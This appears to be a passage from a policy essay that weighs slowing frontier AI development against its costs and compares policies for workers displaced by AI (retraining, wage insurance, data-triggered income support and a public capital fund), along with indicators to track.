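Whether a delay saves lives overall depends on how much it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. In a hypothetical case, a year's delay postpones cures that would have saved two million people, and a catastrophe would kill 200 million. The delay can be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Nobody can measure that reduction, so people who agree about the benefits of AI can still disagree about whether to slow down. Governments could also reduce the number of lives lost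 to a delay by exempting medical uses of existing models, which may remain useful for research for years.

When a leading company delays a new capability, its rivals may not slow down, so the world gets the capability later only until the next company reaches it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models in about five weeks while Anthropic was preparing to wait. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

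The same limit applies to countries. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down, they could delay a capability worldwide by a year at most, and they would lose their lead by doing so. An extra year or two would require China's cooperation or a much longer lead. Amodei wants both, and he supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and on the copying of American models. Those controls might lengthen the lead, but they could also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.

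Another objection is that rules written with the largest companies in mind could protect them from competition. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that large firms can afford compliance more easily and have more influence over the standards. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, also objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who would control it.

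This objection is stronger against some of Amodei's principles than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. But Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law that copied it would slow the leaders and let followers catch up. That would help competition but leave less time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads.

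The Blaze also recalls that Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. That model now looks primitive, and the predicted harm never came. That failed prediction is a good reason to doubt his forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is a weaker reply to his other evidence, because the attack on Hugging Face did happen.

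Other critics think Anthropic is part of the problem. The company says it can set a better example from the front of the race. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too.

Finally, people may waste the extra time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Slowing AI would help such institutions only if they used the delay to start work. An AI company can move its researchers to safety work during that time, but it can't make a legislature write an unemployment law.

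In the example of the worker whose occupation disappears over five years, the law she needs arrives two and a half years late. If a slowdown added two years between the warning and her job loss, the law would still be half a year late. Legislators could gain the same two years by starting earlier, without needing an agreement with China or with AI companies. But they would have to act on a forecast, so the best policies to start with are those that do little harm if the forecast is wrong.

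### Preparing without knowing the pace

Four policies could help displaced workers, and each suits a different pace of progress. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| | If AI levels off | If progress continues | If progress accelerates | Time to prepare | Cost if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More retraining places | Good: skills keep their value | Good if courses are short | Poor: skills date quickly | Years, for staff and courses | Empty places |
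| Wage insurance | Good | Good | Poor if there are few new jobs | One to three years | Low: nobody claims without a pay cut |
| Income support triggered by data | Pays only if adoption causes heavy losses | Pays when losses outrun hiring | Good | One to three years to pass, then months | Low, apart from false alarms |
| Public ownership of capital | Modest, with a risk of losses | Fair, but slow to build | Good if started early | Decades | Depends on what the fund buys |

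The surveyed economists expected a large retraining programme to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026, Carnegie Endowment) reports that the benefits of one important American programme faded, partly because the skills it taught went out of date. Technical and health courses seem to raise pay more than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs are among those most exposed to AI.

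At its recent pace, AI's time horizon would grow 64-fold during a two-year course but less than twofold during a three-month one. Tawil favours short credentials and training on the job. A short course may not be enough for someone who needs a new profession, but it reduces the risk that AI will be able to do the work by the time the student finishes. Governments could also recruit teachers and approve courses now without filling every place, so that they could expand training quickly later.

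**Wage insurance** tops up the earnings of people whose new job pays less than their old one. A worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 might get half the difference, or $7,500 a year, for a few years. Tawil cites research showing that it raised long-term earnings for workers displaced by trade. It also addresses the main loss that Autor and colleagues found after the China shock, when most younger factory workers stayed in the labour market but earned less.

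Spending on wage insurance adjusts automatically, since a government pays little if few people lose their jobs. But wage insurance does nothing for people who are still waiting for a job. On the hypothetical five-year path, they would make up 14% of all workers at the peak.

A legislature can pass a law that starts income support automatically when employment data cross a threshold. This lets it do the slow work, such as choosing who qualifies and building the payment system, before anyone needs the money.

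In the hypothetical country where AI automates 30% of jobs and 2% of workers a year can move into new ones, suppose the warning comes when 1% of all workers are waiting for new work. The table shows how many are waiting when the first payments arrive.

| Time for the middle 80% of automation | Automatic payments, 3 months after the warning | New law, 2 years after | New law, 5 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
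| 30 years | Never needed | Never needed | Never needed |
| 10 years | 1% of workers | 3% | 5% |
| 5 years | 2% | 9% | 14% |

The law would go unused and cost almost nothing if AI progress were slow. If progress were fast, a legislature that waited for the warning and then took five years to act would send the first payments just after the queue had peaked.

The hard part is choosing the data. The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job would be better, since ageing affects it less, but it would miss the youngest workers. A second trigger could follow the hiring of people in their early twenties. An ordinary recession might set off either trigger. That would cost money, but much of the money would still go to people who had lost their income.

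A public fund that owns capital and pays dividends to households, as Chen proposes, would grow slowly. If national income stayed the same and a government put 1% of it each year into a fund with a 4% return, after five years the fund would earn about 0.2% of national income a year, and after thirty years about 2.2%. Rapid AI progress might bring much higher returns when people would need them most.

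A fund that bought only AI companies could lose heavily if progress levelled off and their shares crashed. One that bought a broad range of companies would lose less in a crash but also gain less from rapid progress. That trade-off seems reasonable for a fund meant to protect people. Still, even a broad fund started today could support few of the people who lose their jobs in the next five years.

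Wage insurance and an income-support law prepared in advance but not yet used are the easiest to justify now, because neither costs much if the jobs don't disappear. Together they cover people who find worse jobs and people who find none. Early spending on retraining should go mainly to hiring staff and developing courses, with only limited spending on filling places. A fund is worth starting early only if the government can leave the money alone for years.

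### What to watch

Tawil sorts the people who argue about AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed", such as Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of office work within about ten years. The "patient", such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect the change to take decades. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it destroys. The third camp also includes the economist David Autor, though he thinks only that this outcome is possible with the right policies.

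The camps disagree mainly about how soon AI can do real work reliably and how quickly new jobs will appear. Tawil suggests tracking three kinds of data, and the camps' arguments imply different results for each.

| What to watch | If the alarmed are right | If the patient are right | If the excited are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and reliability on real work | Both rise quickly | Reliability lags far behind | Both may rise, but people keep some essential tasks |
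| AI spending and use at leading firms | Spreads quickly to whole jobs | Grows slowly or stays limited to a few tasks | Grows along with new products and firms |
| Output, pay and hiring in exposed jobs | Output rises while pay and hiring fall | All change slowly | All three rise |

No single test is enough to judge AI's abilities. In March 2026, experts judged GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's on 83% of a set of tasks that take people about seven hours on average. That same month, the best AI tested on freelance projects that take several days matched professional quality on only about 4% of them. Models have improved a great deal since, but an official who had seen only the first result would have had a very different idea of what AI could do from one who had seen only the second.

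Adoption figures can mislead too, because a company that writes one advertisement with AI counts the same as one that has automated a department. Tawil recommends that the American labour department work with AI developers and payroll companies to publish data on how much firms use AI, which researchers could compare with pay and hiring.

He also wants researchers to agree in advance on thresholds for stronger action. The three kinds of data make this easier because they tend to change at different times. Improvements in AI's results on real work give the earliest warning, but many firms may not act on them for years. Falling pay and hiring are much better evidence of harm, but they show up only when people are already losing income.

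A government could match the cost of its response to the strength of the evidence. If AI became reliable at most of a bookkeeper's tasks, officials could draft courses for bookkeepers and test the system for paying income support. If accounting firms then began using AI for whole jobs, colleges could open extra places on those courses. Income support would start only when employment fell. If the first signal was a false alarm, the government would have spent some money on planning, but no bookkeeper would have left a good job because of it.

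But if new firms undercut old ones, employment might fall before the adoption figures change, so the income-support trigger should not depend on the other two signals.
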